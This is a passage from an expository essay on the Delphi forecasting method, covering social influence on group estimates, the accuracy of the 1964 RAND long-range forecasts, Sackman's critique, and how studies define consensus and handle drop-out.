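where cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. If everyone moves by the same share, the covariance is zero and the mean doesn't change, however much the answers converge. The mean improves only if the people whose answers lie on the wrong side move more than the others. If everyone sees one central person's answer c instead, and moves a share s of the way to it, the new mean is m + s(c − m). The whole group's estimate now depends on c.

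Take five panelists who answer 40, 60, 80, 100 and 120 when the true value is 100. The mean is 80.

| What the panelists see and do | Second answers | New mean |
|---|---|---|
| See the mean, all move halfway | 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 80 |
| See the mean, only the two lowest move halfway | 60, 70, 80, 100, 120 | 86 |
| See the answer of 40, all move halfway | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 60 |
| See the answer of 120, all move halfway | 80, 90, 100, 110, 120 | 100 |

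The spread falls by exactly half in the first, third and fourth rows. A facilitator would see the same convergence in all three, although the errors are 20, 40 and 0.

Lorenz's result resembles the first row, and Becker's evenly connected groups resemble the second. Becker and colleagues found that more accurate people revised less, as Dalkey had seen in RAND's holdouts. This pattern isn't guaranteed, and when it is weak the gain in accuracy is small. An experiment with twelve groups could easily miss a gain as small as RAND's, so the studies disagree less than their titles suggest. People's answers converge substantially when they see each other's, and the effect on accuracy depends on who revises most.

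*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (2015) warns that a biased group can converge around a wrong value, and proposes drawing on the people who resist social influence. Like Dalkey's model of holdouts, this works only if they know more than the others.

### When a dominant person helps

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, argue that equal influence is not always best. They reanalysed four experiments, including those of Lorenz and Becker, with 2,885 participants and 54 estimation tasks in total. Their theory compares a plain average of everyone's first answers with a weighted average that gives one randomly chosen person extra influence. Which average is closer to the truth depends on how skewed the first answers are.

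Suppose the true value is 100 and five people answer 20, 50, 100, 200 and 2,000. The mean is 474. If one person dominates, the group's answer might be two-thirds of the mean plus one-third of that person's answer. If the dominant person said 20, 50, 100 or 200, the group's answer falls to between 323 and 383, which is closer to the true value. If they said 2,000, it rises to 983. A dominant person chosen at random therefore improves the estimate four times out of five. If the answers are instead 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120, the mean is already exactly right, so a dominant person either makes the estimate worse or leaves it unchanged.

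The data followed this pattern. For each task, Almaatouq and colleagues measured whether a lognormal or a normal curve fitted the first answers better. Groups with more centralised influence had lower errors on tasks where the lognormal curve fitted better, while groups with more even influence had lower errors on tasks where the normal curve fitted better. Most of the tasks were of the lognormal kind, as RAND's almanac questions had been.

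This is less of a problem for Delphi than it seems, because the comparison uses the arithmetic mean. In the skewed example, the median of the first answers is 100, which is exactly right. The dominant person helped only by moving the group away from an outlier whose size does not affect the median. The theory also measures how often a dominant person helps, not by how much. The average error in the example is 374 with or without one, because one large increase in error cancels out four modest improvements. Almaatouq and colleagues themselves point out that the choice of error measure matters.

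They also distinguish a communication network, which shows who exchanges messages, from an influence network, which shows whose answers influence others. Communication in a Delphi study is as centralised as possible because every message goes through the facilitator, but they class its influence as relatively even. That holds only while the facilitator summarises the answers fairly. A false median, or a summary devoted mostly to one panelist's argument, concentrates influence in one person without the panelists being able to tell.

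### Wishful forecasts

Anonymity and equal influence do not correct a bias that the whole panel shares. One such bias is desirability bias, in which people may consider an event more likely, or expect it sooner, because they want it to happen. Researchers worried about this before Delphi existed. Hadley Cantril, who studied predictions of social events in the 1930s, wrote that when people rely on their own frame of reference, "objectivity is rare, if not impossible, because of ego-involvement". OBrien counts Cantril's work among the inspirations for Delphi, and lists panelists' levels of optimism and pessimism among the traits that researchers had found to affect Delphi results.

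The general evidence for wishful thinking is mixed. Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu tried to produce the bias in a series of experiments and had so little success that they called their 1995 article *The elusive wishful thinking effect*. However, their subjects had no long-standing stake in the outcomes. An engineer who has spent twenty years on a technology may be more prone to the bias, and there is separate evidence of optimism in forecasts of when technologies will arrive.

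Researchers can at least look for a connection between desirability and likelihood when Delphi panelists rate both. In Jillson's national study of drug-abuse policy (1975), panelists rated a long list of objectives for feasibility and desirability. On several objectives, people who didn't consider themselves policy experts thought success was feasible, while the self-rated experts were unsure. Jillson suggested that the non-experts might be overly optimistic. But the experts were more hopeful about reducing the supply of illicit drugs. Each group had only about a dozen people, so neither difference is much evidence for or against wishful thinking.

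Even a strong connection between how desirable and how likely panelists rate events would be hard to interpret. People put money and effort into achieving what they want, so desirable events may really be more likely. Comparing panelists who forecast the same event but disagree about whether it would be welcome is a better test. Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011), in *Desirability bias in foresight*, proposed using panelists' desirability ratings to adjust their forecasts after the fact.

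Suppose panelists who rate a new kind of battery 5 out of 5 for desirability expect it in 2034, while those who rate it 3, the neutral point, expect it in 2042. Each point of desirability goes with a forecast four years earlier. An analyst who removes this effect would move the enthusiasts' forecast back to 2042. This adjustment is an improvement if the enthusiasts are simply hopeful, but it discards the panel's best information if they are the engineers building the battery and have seen a working prototype.

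The correction also works only if panelists differ in how much they want the battery. If they all want it equally, there is nothing to compare, and their bias shifts the median. Feedback won't expose the bias either, because each panelist learns only that the others are just as hopeful. A facilitator can recruit people who would lose out if the battery arrived, such as makers of older batteries, or ask all panelists to list what could delay it before they give a date. Rivals may be biased too, but their errors are likely to be in the opposite direction and so help offset the others' errors in the median.

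## The record in technology forecasting

The long-range forecasting study that made Delphi famous appeared in 1964. Many of the dates its panels gave have now passed, so those forecasts can be checked.

### Six panels and fifty years

For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) asked experts to forecast the next fifty years in six areas: scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Half of these were RAND staff or consultants. The rest, according to Gordon, included the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Each area had its own panel, which answered four questionnaires about two months apart. On average, 14 or 15 people per panel returned each questionnaire, and the membership changed a good deal during the study.

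The science panel's first questionnaire asked for inventions and discoveries that were urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer reduced the replies to 49 possible breakthroughs. In the second round, panelists divided 100 percentage points among a series of periods to show when each breakthrough was likely to happen. A panelist might give an invention a 20 percent chance of arriving by 1972, another 20 percent for 1972 to 1980, and another 20 percent for 1980 to 1990. The total reaches 50 percent about halfway through the third period, so this panelist's even-chance year is 1985. The panel's forecast was the median of its members' even-chance years.

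Gordon and Helmer decided that the science panel already agreed well enough on 10 of the 49 items. They pursued 17 of the others, rewording some, and dropped the rest.

If a panel estimates even-chance years well, about half of the events should happen by the year given, and the rest later or never. One late event is therefore little evidence of how well the panel forecasts, and a fair check needs a set of forecasts.

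### Wider ranges for later dates

The panels disagreed more about events they expected later. On average, the interquartile range was about as wide as the time from 1964 to the median date, and the median lay about a third of the way through the range. If the median forecast was x years away, the range therefore typically ran from 2x/3 to 5x/3 years. For a median date of 2000, 36 years ahead, that is 1988 to 2024.

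The science, automation and space panels also gave a year by which they were 90 percent confident that each event would have happened. That year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the even-chance year, so someone who gave an event an even chance of happening within 20 years would be 90 percent sure of it within 36.

When Gordon and Helmer repeated a question, the interquartile range of the answers typically shrank to about five-eighths of its earlier width. The space panel's ranges were especially narrow for events in the next 15 years. Gordon and Helmer thought this was probably because the space programmes had firm timetables.

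### Fourteen forecasts that have come due

A review of old forecasts can be skewed by picking only the striking successes or the embarrassing failures. One list in the 1964 report avoids this problem because Gordon and Helmer compiled it before the outcomes were known. It contains the other panels' forecasts that might matter for future weapons. For fourteen of them, the year by which the panels gave the event an even chance of happening fell before the end of 2026.

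| Forecast | Even-chance year | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed inspection and destruction of satellites | 1967 | Soviet interceptor destroyed a target satellite in 1968 |
| Global satellite communication system | 1968 | 1969 |
| Crewed inspection of satellites in orbit | 1970 | 1966, if a Gemini crew's visit to an abandoned target vehicle counts |
| Simple, effective fertility control, such as an oral contraceptive | 1970 | US approved the pill in 1960 |
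| New synthetic materials for ultra-light construction | 1971 | Too vague to date |
| Air traffic control that tracks all aircraft | 1974 | Not for all aircraft |
| Widespread automatic decision-making by management | 1979 | Too vague to date |
| Controlled thermonuclear power | 1986 | No |
| Limited control of regional weather | 1990 | No |
| General immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases | 1994 | No |
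| Global transport by ballistic rocket | 2000 | No |
| Direct link between brain and computer that extends intelligence | 2010 (automation panel), 2020 (science panel) | Implants restore some lost abilities but don't extend intelligence |
| Intelligent animals bred for simple labour | 2020 | No |
| International agreements guaranteeing everyone an economic minimum, thanks to automation | 2024 | No |

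The four forecasts for 1970 or earlier were good, although the pill was already on sale when the panel gave its date. Nothing with a later date has clearly happened. Excluding the two vague items, two of the 12 events had happened by the year the panel gave them an even chance of happening by, and only four have happened at all. If the dates had been well judged, about six would have happened by that year, and if the events were also independent, there would be only about a 2 percent chance of two or fewer.

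The panels' forecasts were wrong even allowing for more time. At the typical ratio of 1.8, they would have been 90 percent confident of fusion power by about 2004, regional weather control by 2011 and general immunisation by 2018.

Some of the study's other forecasts did much better than those on the military list, which may contain more dramatic ideas because it was chosen for its military interest. Gordon and Helmer's charts list events in order of median date, so even events printed without a year can be roughly dated. The space panel put a crewed Moon landing between 1968 and 1970, and it took place in 1969. The science panel put a primitive form of artificial life, "at least in the form of self-replicating molecules", between 1986 and 1990, and a chemist made such a molecule in 1986. The same panel saw an even chance that, by 2000, some hereditary defects could be corrected by modifying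 genes. That year, doctors in Paris reported treating infants with a severe inherited immune disorder this way.

The space panel's later forecasts were badly wrong. In Gordon and Helmer's summary, there is a permanent base on the Moon by 1984 and people have landed on Mars by 2000. The panel could take the early dates from existing programmes, but the later ones depended on governments continuing to spend as they had during the race to the Moon.

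### A simpler forecast of population

Unlike most of the panel's forecasts, its population forecasts can be compared with actual figures. The panel's median forecast was 4.3 billion people in 1984, 5.1 billion in 2000 and about 8 billion in 2100. The actual population was about 4.8 billion in 1984 and 6.1 billion in 2000, and it passed 8 billion in 2022. In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short review published by RAND, Bauman (2020) put the error in the 2100 forecast at about 80 years.

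Gordon and Helmer noticed in 1964 that the panel's whole interquartile range for world population lay below a simple extrapolation of past growth. The world then had about 3.1 billion people, and its population was growing by about 2 percent a year. Continuing that rate gives 4.7 billion in 1984 and 6.5 billion in 2000. These figures are wrong by about 0.1 and 0.4 billion, while the panel was wrong by 0.5 and 1.0 billion.

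The panel was right that population growth would slow down, but expected this to happen too soon. The extrapolation leaves out any slowdown, and at 2 percent a year the world would have about 47 billion people in 2100. Gordon and Helmer suspected that the panel's timing was off, and doubted that the forecasts would have stayed so optimistic if the panel had spent another round or two examining its reasons.

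### A machine that passes an IQ test

In its final forecast, the automation panel gave 1990 as the even-chance year for a machine that could understand standard IQ tests and score above 150, with an interquartile range of 1984 to 2000. "Understand" meant only that the machine could answer printed questions in English, possibly with diagrams. Computers still could not do this in 2000. AI models reached that level in the 2020s, about three decades after the panel's date, and by late 2026 the leading ones were solving written problems far harder than any in an IQ test.

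Helmer's *Analysis of the Future* (1967) used this forecast to show how Delphi works. In his account, the panel estimated the date of the IQ machine, exchanged reasons over four rounds, and moved to a much earlier date, "presumably influenced by convincing arguments". The 1964 report shows that the question also changed. The original question asked when computers would become the most significant intelligence on Earth. The third questionnaire replaced it with the IQ test, and the fourth explained what counted as understanding. At least part of the shift to earlier dates must have come from asking about a much easier achievement.

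The last two questionnaires are more comparable, since they differ only in that explanation and in the feedback.

| Questionnaire | Median | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|
| Third | 1995 | 1985–2025 |
| Fourth | 1990 | 1984–2000 |

The wider range included the years when such machines appeared, but the narrower one missed them by more than twenty years. The median also moved further from the truth. Before the fourth round, the facilitators had circulated a relevant but badly mistaken argument from a minority who favored an earlier date because they thought researchers would already have solved problems such as general pattern recognition.

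Other items moved in a better direction. The science panel's even-chance year for correcting hereditary defects went from 1993 to 2000 and stayed there. Its even-chance year for widespread use of non-narcotic drugs to change personality went from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. The last date looks reasonable if one counts tranquillisers and antidepressants, but Gordon and Helmer had reworded this question as well. Because of such changes, neither the improvement nor the IQ error can be attributed entirely to the feedback.

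The automation panel's result is also a different kind of evidence from the results of a one-round survey of AI researchers. Respondents to such a survey don't see each other's answers, so its accuracy depends on their own judgment and on how the surveyors combine the answers. The survey can serve as a baseline for a Delphi study on the same question, much like a panel's first-round median, but it can't show whether feedback helps.

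### The rest of the automation forecasts

The panel expected automation of offices and services to displace a quarter of the workforce in the second half of the 1970s. That did not happen. The panel also expected automatic libraries, which would look up and reproduce documents, in the same period. The web did this about twenty years later, for far more people than any library could serve.

A forecast that joins two ideas can be hard to grade. The panel expected "automated highways and adaptive automobile autopilots" between 1990 and 2010. The autopilots came late, and by late 2026 driverless taxis were carrying passengers in several cities. But they had to navigate ordinary roads on their own because no automated highways had been built. Similarly, the panel expected people to print newspapers and magazines at home from a remote signal. By about the date it gave, many people were reading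 the news on a screen instead.

The panel dated "centralized (possibly random) wire tapping" too late, placing it last among its 25 items and no earlier than 2024. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the US government was already collecting communications data on an enormous scale.

### Whether it happened and whether it happened on time

The forecasts for computer translation were either nearly right or about forty years too early, depending on what counts as translation. The science panel forecast "automated language translators" between 1971 and 1975, and the automation panel forecast a version with correct grammar between 1974 and 1979. In 1977, close to both forecasts, a Canadian system began translating weather bulletins from English into French. Free but clumsy translation of web pages followed in 1997. Fluent translation of ordinary text, which most people would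 expect from a machine called a translator, came only in the 2010s.

In a review he calls cursory, Gordon lists 13 successes, including automated translation, and five big misses, but he doesn't compare dates. All 13 successes come from the science panel's 31 items, while the charts for science, automation, space and weapons contain 136 items. A success rate of 72 percent, calculated as 13 out of 18, would therefore reflect Gordon's selection as much as the panels' accuracy.

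Gordon's summary also made some forecasts easier to satisfy. The panel predicted "reliable weather forecasts", but Gordon listed "more reliable" ones. The panel's item on lasers covered X-rays and gamma rays, but his mentions only X-rays. The changes are small, and he may have been abbreviating, but each turns a doubtful case into a clear success.

The science panel still did fairly well by this generous standard. It gave 19 items at least an even chance of happening by 2000. Gordon counts 13 of these as successes and three as misses, and doesn't mention the other three. The choice of items explains at least some of the contrast with the fourteen forecasts above, since the science list includes developments such as organ transplants, which surgeons were already working on in 1964.

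Bauman also judges the forecasts generously. For the forecast that people would learn by having information recorded directly on the brain, Bauman cites experiments in mice. For the forecast that intelligent animals would be bred for labour, Bauman cites the armed forces' training of marine mammals to find mines. But this is training rather than breeding, and Bauman acknowledges that it was already happening in 1964. Bauman attributes the idea of using gravity control to lift enemy troops off the ground to a panelist, but Gordon and Helmer suggested this military use themselves in the 1964 report.

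Gordon and Helmer admitted that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous. They had sometimes asked for the date of a development that was bound to be gradual, such as the spread of teaching machines. More precise wording would have helped, but they worried that legalistic questions would put panelists off. A facilitator could avoid this problem by keeping the question short and attaching a separate rule for deciding when the event has happened. The explanation added to the IQ question served roughly as such a rule, which makes it possible to score the forecast sixty years later.

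A well-known set of forecasts from the same period, though not from a Delphi panel, shows how much a forecast's score depends on the grader. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered likely by the end of the century. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, reports that about 45 percent came true. Kahn and Wiener had said they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates. If they meant that this share would come true, they were far too confident.

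Andy Hines, a futurist who wondered why earlier reviewers had found such a low success rate, graded 100 forecasts published in 1967, apparently the same list. He found that 49 percent had clearly happened by the turn of the century and another 25 percent were close. Counting the close cases as correct gives a success rate of 74 percent. Open Philanthropy also points out that nobody recorded how likely informed people thought each innovation was at the time. Without that baseline, a correct forecast of something obvious counts as much as a correct forecast of something surprising.

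### Later checks

*Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) reports a less favorable review than Gordon's. Researchers asked contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast to assess it. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many of the contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project. Their harsh criticism is more credible because people usually have some reason to defend their own predictions. But eight years is a short time in which to judge a long-range forecast, and one disappointing project is weak evidence about Delphi in general.

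Some panels have been too pessimistic. In the US Navy forecasts that Linstone and Turoff reviewed in 1975, advances in information processing came sooner than the panels had expected. The 1964 automation panel, by contrast, was too optimistic when it forecast a high-IQ machine. Since experts have erred in both directions even within computing, a facilitator can't correct a forecast by routinely adding or subtracting a few years.

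Japan has the longest series of national technology forecasts made with Delphi. Its government published its first survey in 1971 and has repeated it about every five years, asking large numbers of experts when specific developments will be realised. Japanese evaluators later found that about two-thirds of the topics in the first survey had been realised at least in part, but well under a third in full. Neither figure shows whether the developments came when the experts had expected them.

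Ono and Wedemeyer (1994) checked an earlier Delphi panel's forecasts about communications in Hawaii and took the forecasts' accuracy as evidence that the method was valid. But forecasts may also be accurate because the questions were easy or the panelists knew their subject. Crediting Delphi would require comparing the panel's final forecasts with another forecast of the same events, such as an extrapolation or the median of the panel's first answers. The 1964 population forecasts show that a panel can be less accurate than such an alternative even when it is right about the general direction.

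### Near and distant dates

Forecasters are often said to be too optimistic about the near future and too pessimistic about the distant future. Linstone included this bias in the list of pitfalls that closes the 1975 collection. One plausible explanation is that forecasters overlook the delays in funding, testing and selling a technology when they can see how to build it, and underestimate the chance that someone will find a way when they can't.

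The 1964 forecasts don't fit this pattern well. The forecasts for the first six years were mostly accurate, but many for 20 to 40 years ahead were much too optimistic. The short-range forecasts were largely about space, where the panelists knew the timetables, so they may be weak evidence about other technologies.

The timing of a review can also make a panel look pessimistic about the distant future. Suppose a panel dates one event to 2030 and another to 2060, and a reviewer checks both in 2026. The reviewer can see whether either event has come early but can't yet know whether it will be late, so any visible error is a pessimistic one. If the reviewer counts early arrivals and leaves out everything else as "not yet due", the panel will look too cautious. The reviewer can avoid this bias by checking only events whose forecast dates have passed, including those that came early. Even then,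 the reviewer can't calculate a complete average of the delays, because some late events haven't happened yet.

### Forecasts that change what happens

A published forecast may affect the event it describes. For example, Gordon and Helmer suggest that announcing that the United States was about to lose the race to the Moon might make the country try harder and win. One of their panelists objected that this made some forecasts circular, since the right probability would depend on the one the forecaster published.

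Their answer was to look for a forecast that remains correct after publication. Let f(x) be the probability that the event will happen if the forecaster announces a probability of x. A consistent forecast is a value for which

f(x) = x.

Suppose the chance of losing the race is 0.8 if nobody is alarmed, and that announcing a probability of x lowers it to 0.8 − 0.5x. Announcing 0.8 would reduce the chance to 0.4, making the forecast wrong. Announcing 0.53 would be accurate, because the chance would then be about 0.53. If the resulting chance changes smoothly with x, at least one accurate forecast exists. There is only one when the forecast is self-defeating, but there may be several when it is self-fulfilling, and accuracy alone doesn't determine which one to announce.

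This removes the logical objection but not the practical one, because nobody knows f. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that it also doesn't stop a panelist from giving a false probability to try to change the outcome.

Their own panel on war prevention shows why such forecasts are hard to score. In January 1964, its median estimate of the probability of another major war was 10 percent within ten years and about 20 percent within 25. No such war occurred, which is consistent with the panel's forecast but fits a forecast of 1 percent even better. The risk may also have been much higher at first, then fallen because governments took the kind of measures the panel recommended, such as making command systems and retaliatory forces more secure.

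A forecast's influence on its own outcome is probably more important for national surveys than for the early RAND work. A government that asks experts which technologies are coming may then fund the ones at the top of the list, which makes those forecasts more likely to come true. In 1967, by contrast, Dalkey knew of no case in which anyone had explicitly used a Delphi study to support a specific policy decision.

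## Audits of Delphi studies in use

Many Delphi panels make judgments that no later event will prove right or wrong, such as recommending a treatment or setting priorities for a medical curriculum. Reviewers have instead read the published reports and graded the researchers' methods. These audits are evidence of how carefully the studies were done, but they don't measure accuracy, because a panel can be right or wrong however careful it was.

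Sackman carried out the most hostile audit in 1974, for the organisation that had invented the method. He judged Delphi by the American Psychological Association's 1966 standards for tests and questionnaires, which require test publishers to describe the people they tested and to show that the results are repeatable and predict what they are meant to predict. He concluded that Delphi neglected nearly every major part of the standards, and he wanted governments and companies to stop using it until experiments had established its worth. He was more cautious about individual studies, saying that the evidence suggested but did not prove that most of their results were unreliable.

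Helmer called the report a "singularly vituperative attack" based on misconceptions, though according to OBrien he accepted that many other criticisms of Delphi were justified. The journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted an issue to responses in 1975. In it, Joseph Coates argued that Delphi is for problems on which nothing better than considered judgment is available, so it should not be held to scientific standards of proof. Peter Goldschmidt agreed that many Delphi studies were poor but objected to blaming the method for them.

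Sackman had anticipated another defence, that a Delphi questionnaire isn't a psychological test, and answered that sampling, reliability and validity matter in any experiment on people. That is a good reason to report how uncertain a panel's median is, but a weaker reason to demand everything that test designers do, such as statistical analysis to remove overlapping questions, when a city only wants to know how long its port would be closed. He also didn't compare Delphi systematically with its rivals, so he had little basis for recommending "demonstrably superior" questionnaire methods in its place.

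### Vague questions and quick answers

Sackman compared Delphi questions to inkblots because panelists could read so much into them. In his example, a panel has to say when "mass information utilities" will become commonplace. Someone thinking of printed books could answer the sixteenth century, someone thinking of television the 1950s, and someone thinking of computer services at home the 1980s. He admitted the example was extreme, but Gordon and Helmer had conceded that perhaps a majority of their 1964 questions were ambiguous.

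Delphi's defenders replied that a question about a date or a quantity has an objective answer, but this is true only if all the panelists have the same event or quantity in mind. The charge therefore applies to loosely worded studies. It also supports Goldschmidt's distinction, because a facilitator can write a better question without changing the method, as Gordon and Helmer did when they clarified their IQ-test question.

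Sackman also thought that panelists gave snap judgments. He timed himself on a 207-item questionnaire from Bell Canada and finished in 65 minutes, about 19 seconds per question. He told the study's director that he had no confidence in his answers. One panelist's experience is weak evidence, but long questionnaires are still common. Joseph Martino, a technology forecaster of the time, recommended at most 25 questions. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, reviewed 287 studies published between 2018 and 2021. The median first-round questionnaire had 45 closed questions, and one had 525.

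### Choosing the experts

Delphi reports of the 1970s rarely explained what made someone an expert or how the facilitator had chosen the panel. Sackman cites a *New Yorker* article about a Delphi study, run for US health and safety officials, on safe levels of asbestos exposure for workers. Every member of its health panel except Dr Selikoff had been a paid consultant to the asbestos industry or had received its support for research. Selikoff asked why they should guess at the effects when studies of asbestos workers' deaths had already shown them. Taking the median of a panel's answers does not correct a shared bias like this.

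Sackman wanted facilitators to draw panels as proper samples from a defined population. Defenders of the method usually reply that Delphi panels aren't meant to be representative. This is a good answer if the aim is an accurate estimate, which requires knowledgeable people whose errors offset one another, but a poor one if the report presents the result as the view of a profession.

Reporting has improved, but unevenly. Schifano and Niederberger found that 94 percent of studies gave some information about how they recruited panelists. In 29 percent, participants suggested other participants, which can fill a panel with like-minded colleagues. *Delphi Consensus in Otolaryngology* (2025), a review of 86 papers on ear, nose and throat medicine, reports that only 47 gave explicit criteria for choosing the panel.

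### Would laymen do as well?

Sackman argued that often anyone could do the experts' job, which would make the choice of experts matter less. In a Bell Canada study of future communications services in the home, Michael Bedford found remarkably few differences between 26 experts and 25 housewives. OBrien describes two similar comparisons by Gordon Welty, who reused questions that a panel of 58 senior scientists and science administrators had answered about how technology would affect American values. Welty put the questions to 192 engineering students and later to 43 sociology students, and reported that neither group's judgments differed significantly from the experts'.

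Sackman also ran an informal test in which his students ranked the 1964 forecasts about automation and science by date. Their rankings typically correlated at about 0.70 with the panels'. But the students answered about six years later, and he hadn't shuffled the items. If he used the published order, which runs from the earliest date to the latest, the list itself showed them much of the correct ranking.

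These results don't show that expertise is useless, because a study with about 25 people in each group can easily miss a real difference. Many of the questions also concerned values or domestic life, where it is hard to say who the experts are. O'Brien found one exception, an experiment by Paul Nutt in which groups of experts produced much better health plans than groups of consumers, though the consumers' plans were more innovative. Nutt's groups used the nominal group method, not Delphi.

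Sackman was also quick to dismiss small advantages. Professional forecasts of US gross national product from 1953 to 1963 were off by an average of 10 billion dollars, while forecasts that repeated the previous year's increase were off by 12 billion. He called these results effectively the same, although the experts' error was a sixth smaller. His charge holds for broad social questions but is much weaker where the answer depends on specialised facts. A single relevant fact cut the error of RAND's student groups by more than a third.

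### Two panels, one questionnaire

A single study can't show whether another panel would have given the same answers. Sackman complained that Delphi reports almost never included standard errors, and he cited correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 from Dalkey's 1969 report as evidence of marginal reliability. But those correlations seem to measure how consistently individual students did well, rather than how closely two panels' medians agree.

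In a 1969 study by McLoughlin, two groups of experts separately estimated when the same 55 events would occur. For events expected before 1990, the differences between the two groups' medians had a standard deviation of 3.54 years. Martino considered the results highly consistent. Sackman replied that a deviation of that size left the true median uncertain by seven years in either direction, which is a lot for events expected within about twenty years.

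Sackman's range is too wide, because both panels contribute to the difference between them. If their errors are independent and equally large, the standard deviation for one panel is 3.54/√2 = 2.5 years, which gives a range of about five years either way. Martino was also partly right, because if the medians were spread evenly from 1970 to 1990, differences of this size would imply a correlation of about 0.8 between the panels. The panels would have largely agreed on the order of events, even though any single date could be several years off.

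Neither calculation shows that the dates were right. Sackman also overstated how much unreliability limits accuracy when he wrote that a test can't correlate more strongly with an outcome than with a repeat of itself. In standard test theory, the limit is the square root of the test's reliability, which is its correlation with a repeat. A reliability of 0.8 therefore still allows a correlation of about 0.9 with the outcome. Sackman was right to complain about missing standard errors, but this evidence is not enough to support his claim that Delphi is unreliable in principle.

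### Agreement by suggestion

Sackman called Delphi consensus "specious", comparing it to a 1936 experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif. Sherif put people in a dark room with a fixed point of light, which seems to drift because the eye has nothing to compare it with. People tested alone gave very different estimates of the movement. In groups of two or three, they soon settled on a common figure, although the light had not moved.

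Panels can agree on something false. Sackman cites an early Delphi study of the 1952 US presidential election, in which seven panelists converged over four rounds on Adlai Stevenson, who lost heavily to Dwight Eisenhower. Experiments with false feedback also partly support the charge of conformity. But nobody in Sherif's experiment had any knowledge to share, while a Delphi panel may include someone with relevant experience. A facilitator can't tell from convergence alone whether anyone on the panel has such knowledge.

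Delphi participants don't seem especially worried about manipulation. In a chapter of Linstone and Turoff's collection, John Ludlow reports asking participants in a University of Michigan study whether Delphi could produce a "manipulated and arbitrary consensus". Technical specialists, behavioural scientists and decision-makers were all neutral on average. This is weak reassurance, because panelists can't easily detect manipulation, and Ludlow thought Delphi could be a powerful tool for it.

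The charge that Delphi encourages conformity matters most in studies that aim for agreement. Schifano and Niederberger describe an experiment by Barrios and colleagues in which participants were more likely to move towards the group's opinion when more than 75 percent of the group agreed. Many studies use 75 percent as their threshold for consensus.

### What counts as consensus

Unlike Dalkey, many later users have made agreement the goal. Diamond, Grant and colleagues (2014), in *Defining consensus*, examined a random sample of 100 Delphi studies published between 2000 and 2009. The researchers who ran these studies claimed to assess consensus in 98 of them but defined it in only 72. They concluded that the panel had reached consensus in 86 studies, but they had set a threshold in advance in only 42 of those. Where they defined consensus as a percentage of the panel agreeing, the median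 threshold was 75 percent.

In Schifano and Niederberger's more recent set, 81 percent of studies used percentage agreement, usually with a threshold of 70, 75 or 80 percent. Thresholds ranged from 40 to 100 percent. Researchers said they had chosen their definition of consensus in advance in 36 percent of studies and afterwards in 3 percent. In the other 61 percent, the timing was unclear or missing. Reporting across the field is probably worse than these figures suggest, because the review included only studies that defined consensus. Schifano and Niederberger had discarded 194 of 490 papers because they couldn't tell whether the study was a Delphi or how the researchers had determined consensus.

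An invented example shows why the definition matters. Twenty panelists rate two proposals for the port from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| | Store a spare crane | Keep barges on call |
|---|---|---|
| Panelists giving 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3, 1, 0, 8, 8 | 0, 0, 6, 14, 0 |
| At least 75% give 4 or 5 | Pass (80%) | Fail (70%) |
| At least 70% give 4 or 5 | Pass (80%) | Pass (70%) |
| At least 75% give the same rating | Fail (40%) | Fail (70%) |
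| Interquartile range of 1 or less | Pass (1) | Pass (1) |
| Standard deviation of 1 or less | Fail (1.4) | Pass (0.5) |
| At least 70% give 4 or 5, and under 15% give 1 or 2 | Fail (20% give 1 or 2) | Pass (none do) |

The panel has reached consensus on the crane but not the barges if consensus means at least 75 percent agreement, and on the barges but not the crane if it means a standard deviation below a set limit. The percentage threshold doesn't measure how strongly the minority objects, whereas strong objections raise the standard deviation sharply. Either definition can be reasonable, but a facilitator who chooses between them after seeing the answers can choose which item is reported as having consensus.

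The rating scale has a similar effect. Schifano and Niederberger cite Lange and colleagues, who compared three-, five- and nine-point scales, all with a 75 percent threshold. The nine-point scale produced the most consensus and the five-point scale the least, but the scales also differed in how many points counted as agreement. Labels can also broaden the meaning of consensus, as in one study in the review that graded its results from "perfect consensus" down to "large minority".

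### Who leaves before the end

Agreement can also rise because panelists drop out. Suppose four of the six panelists who gave the barges a 3 don't return for the next round, and everyone who remains gives the same rating as before. The share giving 4 or 5 rises from 14 out of 20 to 14 out of 16, or 88 percent, which passes all three common thresholds.

In Schifano and Niederberger's review, panels that did not grow were on average 19 percent smaller in the last round than in the first, so a loss of four in twenty is about average. In earlier studies, response could be low from the first round. Sackman mentions one from 1968 in which only 19 percent responded to the first questionnaire.

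Drop-out does the most damage when dissenters leave. Bedford found that people who dropped out of the home communications study were considerably more critical of it than those who stayed. Sackman could find no other study of Delphi drop-outs, and the evidence is still limited. Schifano and Niederberger report that most studies don't consider why people left.

Facilitators often make dropout permanent by inviting only those who completed the previous round. In an experiment by Boel and colleagues, 61 percent responded when the researchers invited everyone to every round, compared with 46 percent when they invited only previous respondents. Inviting everyone takes little effort and lets panelists who miss one questionnaire rejoin. A facilitator can also recalculate the first-round result using only the people who finished. In the port example, agreement among those 16 people was already 88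 percent in the first round, so the recalculation would show that nobody had been persuaded.

Many studies also drop a question once the panel agrees on it. This shortens the questionnaire, but researchers then can't see whether the agreement would have lasted. Only 9 percent of the studies in the review used stability as a reason to stop, and 46 percent gave no clear stopping rule.

### Reporting guidelines

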